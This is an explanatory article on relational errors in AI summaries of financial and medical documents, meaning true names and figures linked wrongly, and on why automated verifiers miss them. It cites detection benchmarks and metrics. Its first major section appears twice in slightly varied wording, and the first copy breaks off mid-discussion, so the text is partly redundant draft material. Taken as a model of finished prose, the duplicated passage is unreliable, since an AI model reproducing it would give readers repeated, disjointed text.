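# Relational errors in AI summaries of financial reports and medical evidence, and why automated verifiers miss them

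## What a relational error is and how automated verifiers read a summary

A relational error is a statement whose names and numbers all appear in the source but are linked incorrectly. It is one kind of hallucination, which is generated text that the source does not support. Language models still make such mistakes when they answer questions about annual reports, medical studies and patient records, so developers often use a second program, called a verifier, to check the text before it reaches the reader. The verifier receives the source and the generated text and decides whether the source supports the text. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, call this a common safeguard in finance, where a wrong figure can end up in investment research or advice to a client.

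A constructed example shows the difficulty. Suppose a company report contains this sentence:

> Northern revenue rose from $40 million in 2024 to $46 million in 2025; Southern revenue fell from $46 million to $40 million.

And suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Southern revenue rose from $40 million to $46 million.

Every word in the summary also appears in the source, but the summary is false because the rise was in the Northern region. No single word is the mistake, because the summary could be corrected either by replacing "Southern" with "Northern" or by replacing "rose" with "fell" and swapping the two figures.

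The matching medical example, also constructed, swaps two rates. The source reads, "Nausea affected 12% of patients on the drug and 4% of patients on placebo." The summary reads, "Nausea affected 4% of patients on the drug and 12% of patients on placebo." A reader of the summary would conclude that the drug prevents nausea.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, list relational errors as the core limitation of their detector, which flags invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. In a relational error the entities are real, so "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect". Real cases look much like the constructed ones. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, reproduce one from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 model responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported words.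 In the source, the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the model's answer has "the highest 75%".

### The links that can break

The table gives one constructed example for each link that matters in financial and medical text.

| Link | Source | Summary with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Northern earned $46 million, Southern $40 million | Southern earned $46 million |
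| Period | Revenue was $40 million in 2024 and $46 million in 2025 | Revenue was $46 million in 2024 |
| Unit | Costs rose 5 percent; the profit margin rose 2 percentage points | The profit margin rose 2 percent |
| Direction | Southern revenue fell by $6 million while Northern revenue rose | Southern revenue rose by $6 million |
| Comparator | The drug cut relapses by 30% against placebo and by 5% against the older drug | The drug cut relapses by 30% against the older drug |
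| Population | Bleeding was more frequent in patients over 75, but not in the trial as a whole | Bleeding was more frequent in the trial as a whole |
| Cause versus association | Patients who took the drug had fewer fractures | The drug prevents fractures |

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors by which part of the sentence is wrong. Its sample text reports that the first Ebola vaccine won US approval in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 makes a circumstance error, the class for a wrong time, place, manner or direction. A summary that says a COVID-19 vaccine was approved in 2019 makes an entity error, a class that also covers swapped roles. Writing "rejected" instead of "approved" is a predicate error. Putting the human trials before the sequencing of the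 virus is a discourse-link error, the class for wrong order or wrong cause. In every example except "rejected", the summary misplaces something that appears in the source text.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of invented content. The records described a patient as generally healthy before his present symptoms, but a model summarising his medical history added a history of Parkinson's disease. This error is comparatively easy to catch because a search for "Parkinson's" in the passages finds nothing. Relational errors instead misrepresent words taken from the source, which the survey *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) calls "intrinsic" errors.

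Omissions are a third problem. Most verifiers miss them because they only check whether the source supports the sentences in the summary. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give the example of a bank report with revenue of $42.4 billion, net interest income of $22.9 billion and $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of recession fears. A summary that leaves out the bad-loan provision still gets a perfect score of 1.0 from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check sentences against a document, because every sentence in the summary is true.

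Katwe and colleagues also counted errors by type. Relational errors made up 51.8% of the errors in medical summaries and 35.7% in financial ones, where wrong quantities were the most common error at 39.2%. These shares are weak evidence about current models. Of the five batches of summaries, two came from BART-large and T5-small, which are old and small, and another consisted of human summaries to which the researchers had deliberately added errors.

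### Retrieval-augmented generation

Many of the systems under test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) rather than summarising a single document. The system fetches passages, and a language model then writes from them. Leung and colleagues built a RAG pipeline of a kind now common in industry. It splits documents into chunks and stores each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, a separate model reranks them, and the language model writes an answer from the top few.

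A relational error can begin before the model starts writing. In one case from Leung and colleagues, the passage with the answer used "the country" where the question used "the Philippines", and the retriever ranked the passage too low for it to be used. A chunk from an annual report can similarly lose its year or business segment if the heading that names them is in the previous chunk. Other errors arise during writing. When asked what sentences two defendants had received, the model gave four years for one and mentioned only a right to appeal "this judgment" for the other. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the model merging facts about two people.

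The verifier usually receives the same passages as the writer, which makes it a shared-evidence check. "Supported" then means only that those passages support the statement. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly, counting a true statement as unfaithful if it is absent from the passages. Under the same rule, last year's figure passes if the retriever fetched last year's report instead of this year's. Only an independent-source check, which uses a source fetched separately from what the writer read, could expose that error.

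### How each family of verifier works

Two common kinds of verifier, those that match names and numbers and those that measure embedding similarity, cannot reliably catch the revenue error even when they work as designed. Natural language inference, span detectors, LLM judges, claim splitting and knowledge-graph checks can catch it in principle, but each can still miss it.

**Matching names and numbers.** The program extracts names and numbers from the two texts and compares the sets. For quantities, Katwe and colleagues accept a match under any of four rules: the values are identical, they lie within 5% of each other, one can be calculated from others, or two date expressions mean the same day. In the revenue example, the summary yields Southern, $40 million and $46 million, and the source contains all three, so the summary passes. Their program also attaches each number to a nearby noun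 phrase, but uses this only to break ties between several matching numbers. Even a strict check of such pairs would miss the error here, since the source gives both figures for Southern revenue. The 5% rule is meant to allow for rounding, but it would also match this year's $46 million to last year's $45 million.

A related but cruder method counts the word sequences that a summary shares with its source. Chen and colleagues computed the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source, for 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. The false revenue summary has seven three-word sequences, four of which are in the source, so it scores 0.57, slightly above the median for faithful answers. A correct paraphrase, "Sales in the South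 dropped by $6 million", scores zero.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The assumption, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) puts it, is that a faithful model's output should be semantically close to its sources. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses this score for a response r and retrieved documents d:

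score(r) = 1 − max over d of cos(v(r), v(d))

Here v is the vector of a text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. A high score means a probable hallucination. The revenue summary has the same subject as its source and uses only words from it, so its score will be low. The medical summary uses exactly the same words as its source in a different order.

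Sinha tested how much this matters by setting the cut-off to catch about 95% of hallucinations. When the wrong answers were answers to other questions, the method, combined with two related scores, raised no false alarms. When the wrong answers were plausible errors written by ChatGPT, the same combination flagged every correct answer too, and the embedding score alone did no better. A different method could detect many of these errors. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 67% of them and wrongly flagged only 7% of correct answers. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to the same 67% catch rate would still flag about 78% of correct answers.

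**Natural language inference.** NLI is the task of labelling a sentence as entailed by a given text, contradicted by it, or neutral to it. An NLI model outputs a probability for each label. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, apply it sentence by sentence:

1. Split the document and the summary into sentences.
2. Compute the entailment probability for every pair of a document sentence and a summary sentence.
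3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability, that is, the best support anywhere in the document.
4. Average these values into one score for the summary.

In Laban and colleagues' worked example, the highest entailment scores for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The document barely supports the last sentence, yet the average is 0.67, so a cut-off at 0.5 would accept the whole summary. Averaging hides a bad sentence even more in a longer summary, since nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89. Sinha's version of the NLI score instead takes the minimum over sentences, which is 0.04 in the worked example. Splitting the text into sentences also matters. When Laban and colleagues gave the model the whole document and the whole summary at once, it returned a 0.91 probability of entailment.

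A competent NLI model should label the revenue summary a contradiction, but combining the scores can discard that result. The basic SummaC method keeps only the entailment probabilities and takes the highest. If the report had one sentence for each region, the Northern sentence would differ from the summary by little more than a name and two dates. If the model mistook that sentence for support, its high entailment probability would become the score, and the contradiction with the Southern sentence would have no effect.

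**Span detectors** mark the unsupported words in an answer. LettuceDetect joins the passages, the question and the answer into one sequence and gives each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) a probability of being hallucinated. It then merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span. The model is small and checks 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics processor. Because its input includes the source, it can learn to mark a false link, but which words it should mark is ambiguous. An annotator who assumes the region is correct would mark "rose" and the figures, while one who assumes the movement is correct would mark "Southern". The detector learns whichever convention its training data follow, and if those data contain few relational errors, it has little chance to learn to mark them.

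An **LLM judge** is a language model that receives the source, the generated text and an instruction to grade whether the source supports the text. It can in principle catch the revenue error, since it can compare the two statements about the Southern region directly. The instruction can also name this type of error. For example, the judge prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) assigns a 2 to a "reversed relation", on a scale where 5 means fully faithful.

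A judge's accuracy depends heavily on such wording. Chen and colleagues raised one judge's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6% by prompting it to decide whether an answer was hallucinated before identifying the kind of error. I don't expect the full gain in practice.

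## What a relational error is and how automated verifiers read a summary

A relational error is a statement whose names and numbers all appear in the source but are linked incorrectly. It is one kind of hallucination, which is generated text that the source does not support. Language models still make such mistakes when they answer questions about annual reports, medical studies and patient records, so developers often put a second program, called a verifier, between the model and the reader. The verifier receives the source and the generated text and decides whether the source supports the text. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, call verifiers a common safeguard in finance, where a wrong figure can end up in investment research or advice to a client.

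A constructed example shows the difficulty. Suppose a company report contains this sentence:

> Northern revenue rose from $40 million in 2024 to $46 million in 2025; Southern revenue fell from $46 million to $40 million.

And suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Southern revenue rose from $40 million to $46 million.

Every word in the summary also appears in the source, but the summary is false because the rise occurred in the Northern region. No single word is the mistake, because the summary could be corrected either by replacing "Southern" with "Northern" or by replacing "rose" with "fell" and swapping the two figures.

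The medical example, also constructed, swaps two rates. The source reads, "Nausea affected 12% of patients on the drug and 4% of patients on placebo," and the summary reads, "Nausea affected 4% of patients on the drug and 12% of patients on placebo." A reader would conclude that the drug prevents nausea.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that flags invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. The paper lists relational errors as the detector's core limitation because the entities are real and "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect". Real cases look much like the constructed ones. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reproduces one from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 model responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. In the source, the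 third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the model wrote "the highest 75%".

### The links that can break

The table gives one constructed example for each link that matters in financial and medical text.

| Link | Source | Summary with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Northern earned $46 million, Southern $40 million | Southern earned $46 million |
| Period | Revenue was $40 million in 2024 and $46 million in 2025 | Revenue was $46 million in 2024 |
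| Unit | Costs rose 5 percent; the profit margin rose 2 percentage points | The profit margin rose 2 percent |
| Direction | Southern revenue fell by $6 million while Northern revenue rose | Southern revenue rose by $6 million |
| Comparator | The drug cut relapses by 30% against placebo and by 5% against the older drug | The drug cut relapses by 30% against the older drug |
| Population | Bleeding was more frequent in patients over 75, but not in the trial as a whole | Bleeding was more frequent in the trial as a whole |
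| Cause versus association | Patients who took the drug had fewer fractures | The drug prevents fractures |

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sort errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong. In their sample text, the US approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 makes a circumstance error, which covers a wrong time, place, manner or direction. A summary that says a COVID-19 vaccine was approved in 2019 makes an entity error, a class that also covers swapped roles. Writing "rejected" instead of "approved" is a predicate error. Putting the human trials before the sequencing of the virus is a discourse-link error, which covers wrong order and wrong cause.

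Relational errors differ from invented content. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the medical history of a patient who had been generally healthy before his present symptoms, and it supplied a history of Parkinson's disease. This error is comparatively easy to catch because a search for "Parkinson's" in the source passages finds nothing. The survey *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) calls errors that misrepresent words taken from the source "intrinsic", and relational errors belong in that category.

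Most verifiers miss omissions because they start from the summary's sentences and look for support in the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give the example of a bank report with revenue of $42.4 billion, net interest income of $22.9 billion and $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of recession fears. A summary that leaves out the bad-loan provision but contains only true sentences gets a perfect score of 1.0 from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check sentences against a document.

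Katwe and colleagues also counted errors by type. Relational errors made up 51.8% of the errors in medical summaries and 35.7% in financial ones, where wrong quantities were the most common type at 39.2%. These shares are weak evidence about current models, because the machine-written summaries came from BART-large and T5-small, which are old and small, and the test material included human summaries into which the researchers had inserted errors.

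### Retrieval-augmented generation

Many of the systems under test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of summarising a single document. They fetch passages, and a language model writes from them. Leung and colleagues built a pipeline of a kind now common in industry. It splits documents into chunks and stores each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. A separate model reranks these chunks, and the top few go to the model that writes the answer.

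A relational error can begin before the model starts writing. In one case from Leung and colleagues, the retriever ranked the passage with the answer too low to use because it had "the country" where the question had "the Philippines". A chunk from an annual report can similarly lose its year or business segment if the heading that names them is in the previous chunk. Other errors arise during writing. When asked what sentences two defendants received, the model reported four years for one and only a right to appeal for the other. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the model mixing up facts about two people.

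The verifier usually receives the same passages as the writer, which makes it a shared-evidence check. "Supported" then means only that those passages support the statement. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly and counts a true statement as unfaithful if it is absent from the passages. But if the retriever fetched last year's report instead of this year's, last year's figure passes. Catching that error requires an independent-source check, which compares the summary with a source fetched separately from what the writer read.

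### How each family of verifier works

Two common types of verifier, those that match names and numbers and those that measure embedding similarity, cannot reliably catch the revenue error even when they work as designed. Natural language inference, span detectors, LLM judges, claim splitting and knowledge-graph checks can catch it in principle, but each can miss it for its own reasons.

The simplest method is matching, in which the program extracts names and numbers from both texts and compares the sets. For quantities, Katwe and colleagues accept a match under any of four rules: the values are identical, they lie within 5% of each other, one follows from others by arithmetic, or two date expressions mean the same day. In the revenue example, the program extracts Southern, $40 million and $46 million from the summary, and the source contains all three, so the summary passes. Their program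 attaches each number to a nearby noun phrase, but only to break ties between several matching numbers. Even a strict check of these pairs would miss the error, because the source gives both figures for Southern revenue. The 5% rule, meant to allow for rounding, could also hide an error. If last year's figure were $45 million, this year's $46 million would match it.

A cruder, related method counts the word sequences an answer shares with its source. Chen and colleagues computed the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source, for 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. Four of the seven three-word sequences in the false revenue summary occur in the source, so it scores 0.57, slightly above the median for faithful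 answers. A correct paraphrase, "Sales in the South dropped by $6 million", scores zero.

Embedding similarity moves from words to meanings, or tries to. An embedding model turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The assumption, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), is that a faithful model's output lies close to its sources. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses this score for a response r and retrieved documents d:

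score(r) = 1 − max over d of cos(v(r), v(d))

Here v is the vector of a text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. A high score suggests a hallucination. The revenue summary shares its subject and all its words with the source, so its score will tend to be low. The medical twin has exactly the same words as its source, in a different order.

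Sinha set the cut-off to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then measured how many correct answers were also flagged. When the wrong answers came from other questions, the method, combined with two related scores, flagged no correct answers. On plausible errors written by ChatGPT, it flagged every correct answer, and the embedding score alone did no better. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, was better at telling these errors from correct answers. It caught fewer of the errors, 67%, but wrongly flagged only 7% of correct answers. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to the same catch rate would still flag about 78% of correct answers.

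Natural language inference (NLI) asks a question closer to the point: does a given text entail a sentence, contradict it, or do neither? An NLI model outputs a probability for each of these labels. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, apply it sentence by sentence:

1. Split the document and the summary into sentences.
2. Compute the entailment probability for every pair of a document sentence and a summary sentence.
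3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability, that is, the best support anywhere in the document.
4. Average these values into one score for the summary.

In Laban and colleagues' worked example, the best entailment scores for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The document gives the last sentence almost no support, yet the average is 0.67, so the summary would pass a cut-off of 0.5. In a longer summary, one bad sentence lowers the average less. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89. Sinha's NLI score takes the minimum over sentences, so a single bad sentence determines the result. Splitting the text into sentences also matters. When Laban and colleagues gave the model the whole document and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

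A competent NLI model should label the revenue summary a contradiction, but the scoring step can still discard that result. The basic SummaC method keeps only the entailment probabilities and takes their maximum. If the report had one sentence for each region, the Northern sentence would differ from the summary by a name and two dates. If the model mistook that sentence for support, its high entailment probability would set the score, and the contradiction with the Southern sentence would have no effect.

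Span detectors mark the unsupported words themselves. LettuceDetect joins the passages, the question and the answer into one sequence and gives each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) a probability of being hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 are merged into a highlighted span. The model is small and checks 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics processor. Its input includes the source, so it can learn to mark a false link, but the same error can be marked in different places. An annotator would mark "rose" and the figures if they took the region as given, or "Southern" if they took the movement as given. Which words the detector marks depends on how such errors were annotated in its training data.

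An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade whether a source supports another model's text. It can in principle compare the two statements about the Southern region and reject the summary. Its instructions can also name this kind of error. The judge prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a scale on which 5 means fully faithful and a "reversed relation" scores 2. Results depend heavily on such wording. Chen and colleagues raised a judge's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6% with a prompt that asks first whether an answer is hallucinated and only then what kind of error it contains. Some of that gain may not carry over to practice, because the prompt also let the judge consult the correct answer, which a deployed verifier does not have.

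Judges, NLI models and span detectors can all work on smaller pieces of text. RT4CHART, the verifier of Yu and colleagues, first has a language model split the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. The model works without the source, so the source cannot influence how it words the claims. A judge then compares each claim with overlapping blocks of 25 source sentences and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless. A contradiction in one block overrides support in another, which is the reverse of SummaC. Next, the judge checks each claim against the full source, and a single failed claim flags the whole answer. With GPT-4o mini in every role, this procedure found 71.8% of the hallucinated answers in a set of 408, compared with 63.0% for a single direct prompt to the same model.

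The gain depends on careful splitting. Yu and colleagues instruct the splitter to preserve negations, quantities and time markers, and the period error in the table shows why. "Revenue was $46 million in 2024" is false, but if the splitter drops the year, the source supports the remaining claim, "Revenue was $46 million".

A knowledge-graph check rewrites a claim as an explicit triple of subject, relation and object, such as "ibuprofen, may cause, bleeding", and looks it up in a database of such triples, the knowledge graph. Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, added this step to an NLI check because NLI can miss an answer that has the right entities but the wrong relation or swapped roles. In their system, a conflict with the graph overrides a favourable NLI result. The revenue summary becomes "Southern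 revenue, rose to, $46 million", which conflicts with a graph in which that revenue fell to $40 million.

A triple has no slot for the year, however, so "Southern revenue, was, $46 million" could match the 2024 figure unless the graph also stores the period. Loose matching can also undo the benefit. Katwe and colleagues treat two triples as the same when the cosine of their embeddings reaches 0.85, which could match "Northern revenue rose" with "Southern revenue rose" because they differ by only one word. The graph also has to contain the fact, which is realistic for company figures because company filings include machine-readable tags called XBRL.

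### Precision, recall, F1 and MCC

To score a verifier, researchers run it on claims or answers that people have already labelled and count four outcomes. Take a wrong claim as the thing to find. A true positive (TP) is a wrong claim that the verifier flags, and a false positive (FP) is a correct claim that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a correct claim that it passes. A false negative (FN) is a wrong claim that it passes, also called a false accept. Then:

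- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are justified
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The last measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no better than chance. Some papers, such as Laban and colleagues', treat consistent summaries as the positive class instead of inconsistent ones. Recall then measures the share of consistent summaries that the verifier accepts.

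Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a verifier flags 20 claims, 18 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 96.6% and its precision is 0.90, but the other 32 wrong claims still reach the reader. Its recall is therefore only 0.36, its F1 is 0.51 and its MCC is 0.56.

Recall on wrong claims matters most here because the two mistakes have such different prices. A false alarm costs someone a look at the source. A false accept goes out with the verifier's approval, and a relational error gives the reader no other warning, since every name and figure in it is familiar from the document. Yu and colleagues make the same judgement for auditing in general. Their comparison on RAGTruth++, a more thoroughly annotated part of RAGTruth, shows how far precision and recall can drift apart:

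| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara (commercial consistency score) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808 | 0.983 | 0.887 |

Vectara's score never accused a sound answer, and it let nearly three quarters of the hallucinated ones through.

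Recall alone is also misleading, because a verifier that flags everything has a recall of 1. Accuracy and F1 can also be high for such a verifier when most of the test items are wrong. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, 3,654 of 4,086 answers were hallucinated. Flagging every answer would give an accuracy of 89%, higher than the 80.2% of their original judge, and an F1 of 0.94, but an MCC of 0 by the usual convention.

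The choice of test data affects scores just as much. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven detectors on six tasks. The scores here come from the five that mark exact words, since the other two judge only whole sentences. LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 0.833 on question answering from RAGTruth, its own training source, but 0.242 on FAVABench, a set of open questions from elsewhere. GPT-5-mini's scores varied less across tasks, and letting it reason before answering raised its average from 0.425 to 0.498. The labels are also unreliable. When annotators rechecked the RAGTruth++ answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865, so a detector scored against the old labels would have lost precision for correctly flagging errors they missed. A single score also averages over different kinds of error. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the judge's miss rate ranged from 5.3%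 for one kind to 46.8% for another.

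## Tests that change one link at a time

Researchers test whether verifiers miss wrong links more often than invented names or numbers by changing one link in a correct text and recording whether the verifier notices. In the clearest test of this kind, from 2026, LLM judges caught every invented detail and nearly all wrong dates and places, but accepted about half of the texts that reversed cause and effect, or before and after.

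### Word overlap as a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) documented the underlying weakness with HANS, a test set of sentence pairs for NLI models. In each pair, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading language model, labelled most pairs like this one as entailed and scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. Its training data contained few pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, so judging by shared words had worked well.

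*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests the same habit with paraphrases. Its pairs include "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on the older paraphrase collections scored below 40%, and adding PAWS pairs to their training data raised this to 85%. The models could learn to use word order, but their earlier training data had rarely required it.

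In 2021, Pagnoni and colleagues used their FRANK typology to compare metrics for summaries separately on each class of error. In *InFi-Check* (2026), Bai, Si and colleagues tested newer models on the FRANK summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on faulty summaries and its accuracy on clean ones. GPT-5 reached 76.5% and GPT-4o 74.4%, compared with 66.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

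The models did worse when they had to name the type of error. OpenAI's o3 correctly labeled 54% of the wrong verbs, 13% of the wrong times and places, and 4% of the errors in order or cause. It also labeled only 14% of the invented details correctly, so its low scores were not limited to relational errors. The scoring is also harsh, because many FRANK summaries contain several errors and a model tends to report only one.

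### Detectors that look for entities

Some detectors leave out relational errors by design. Obeso and colleagues' detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model generates text. For each token, it estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. Training it requires a label for every token, so the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out names, dates and citations and check them by web search. These results are easy to turn into token labels because an entity has a clear beginning and end. A claim such as "Southern revenue rose" is harder to label this way because it is complete only at its last word.

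On text from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe found 72% of the invented entities in answers to general factual questions and 71% in answers to health questions. In both cases, the threshold let it wrongly flag 10% of the real entities. In an answer with 10 invented and 90 real entities, it would therefore flag about 7 of the invented ones and 9 of the real ones. The pipeline that labelled the entities also made errors. When the researchers inserted 904 false facts into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, it found 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

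All these figures are for the errors that the method targets. Obeso and colleagues give no detection rate for relational errors, though the probe may catch some. On mathematics problems, which usually contain no invented entity, the probe found 65% of the wrong answers at the same false-alarm rate.

Newer work on RAG still focuses on entities. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares small factual units with the retrieved evidence, because hallucinations often concern names, dates and quantities. The name and two quantities in the false revenue summary all appear in the source, so an entity check catches the error only if it also compares what each figure belongs to in the summary and in the source.

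### Detection rates by type of error

Bai and colleagues ran the clearest test of single changes. They had language models write faithful summaries of BBC news stories and Wikipedia articles of 300 to 1,000 words. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then planted one error in each copy, following a fixed recipe. One recipe reverses the order or the causal direction of two events. Another merges two sentences so that one person gets credit for what two people did. A third shortens a term in a way that changes its meaning, for example from "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". After filtering, the test set held 267 faulty texts and 252 clean ones. Human annotators rechecked 140 of these texts and disputed only two, both from the clean group.

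The paper's main scores count a judge as right only if it names the exact type of error. By that measure GPT-4o scored 0% on reversed links. For a verifier this is too strict, since a judge that flags a false sentence for the wrong reason still stops it. The paper also reports how often each judge answered "No Error", which gives the false accepts directly:

| Planted error | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 |
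|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb, or a forecast stated as fact | 3 of 85 | 5 of 81 | 1 of 81 |
| Swapped entity or over-shortened term | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 0 of 28 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| Wrong pronoun or merged subjects | 4 of 63 | 11 of 61 | 1 of 58 |
| Reversed order or cause | 18 of 30 | 15 of 29 | 11 of 28 |
| Invented detail | 0 of 38 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 33 |

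Together the three judges passed 44 of 87 reversed links, 11 of 60 swapped entities and shortened terms, and none of 108 invented details. Some relational errors are therefore much harder to catch than others. A wrong date was about as easy to catch as an invented detail, perhaps because the judge can find the right date in a single sentence. To check which of two events came first, it may have to combine several sentences.

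The groups are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The 95% interval for the share of faulty texts that GPT-4o passed is 42% to 75% for reversed links, while for invented details its upper limit is 9%. GPT-4o's overall score of 88% of faulty texts flagged obscures this difference, because only 30 of the 267 texts contained a reversed link.

*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller verifiers, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, on about 7,000 errors of 14 types from 17 test sets. Most of the errors came from real model output rather than being planted. The table gives the lowest and highest share that any of the six caught.

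| Type of error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fact added | 78% | 93% |
| Wrong entity, attribute or source | 80% | 91% |
| Wrong number or unit | 80% | 89% |
| Wrong time, place or sequence | 59% | 78% |
| Wrong cause, condition or comparison | 40% | 75% |
| Qualifier dropped or changed | 23% | 46% |

Here too, verifiers caught a wrong entity about as often as an added fact, but caught errors of cause and comparison less often. They caught dropped qualifiers, such as the missing "in patients over 75" in the earlier bleeding example, even less often. The figures for time and place differ from those of the larger judges, but they rest on few cases, since time and place errors made up only 0.5% of the total.

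The way a verifier divides the text can also remove the link it should check. Yin and colleagues give the example "Its body is made of titanium", which can't be judged without the earlier sentence that names the phone. Their verifier reads each sentence together with the preceding ones. When they trained and ran it without the preceding sentences, its F1, averaged over faulty and clean sentences, fell from 92.2% to 88.6% on summaries of council meetings.

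Neither paper gives separate rates by error type for company reports or medical texts. Yin and colleagues describe one financial case, in which the verifiers themselves made relational errors. The claim that a company's net change in cash in 2016 was −312 was true, because the cash flows from operations, investing and financing were 262, −472 and −102. Two verifiers treated the year-end balance as the change during the year. A third subtracted the 2016 balance from the 2017 balance, which gave the change for the wrong year.

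A small test on research data produced a more extreme result. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a language model checked a table of facts that reviewers had taken from ten sources. The researchers had swapped two columns and also swapped rows, which put 40 correct entries in the wrong cells. The model approved all 40 and cited page numbers for them. But it also missed nine of ten wrong publication dates and three of four random pieces of text, so the test is better evidence that the model was a weak checker than that it had special difficulty with links.

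### Hard cases and disputed labels

When researchers plant an error, they know what it is. To identify errors that models make on their own, they depend on human annotators, who miss some and disagree about others.

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected hard cases. They ran five detectors on ten language models' summaries of each passage and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Some passages described two unrelated people in the same profession, to make the models more likely to mix them up. After further exclusions, 11 annotators labelled 660 summaries. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

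The selection explains part of this low score, since at least one of the five detectors must be wrong whenever they disagree. But the three versions of MiniCheck were not used in the selection and still scored only between 50.5% and 55.0%, so the summaries seem hard for detectors in general. The result is weak evidence about how detectors perform on ordinary summaries, and without scores by error type, it does not show how many of the hard cases were relational.

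The annotators found these summaries hard to judge too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 for summaries that they called either consistent or clearly wrong, and 0.58 once "questionable" became a third option. Those figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

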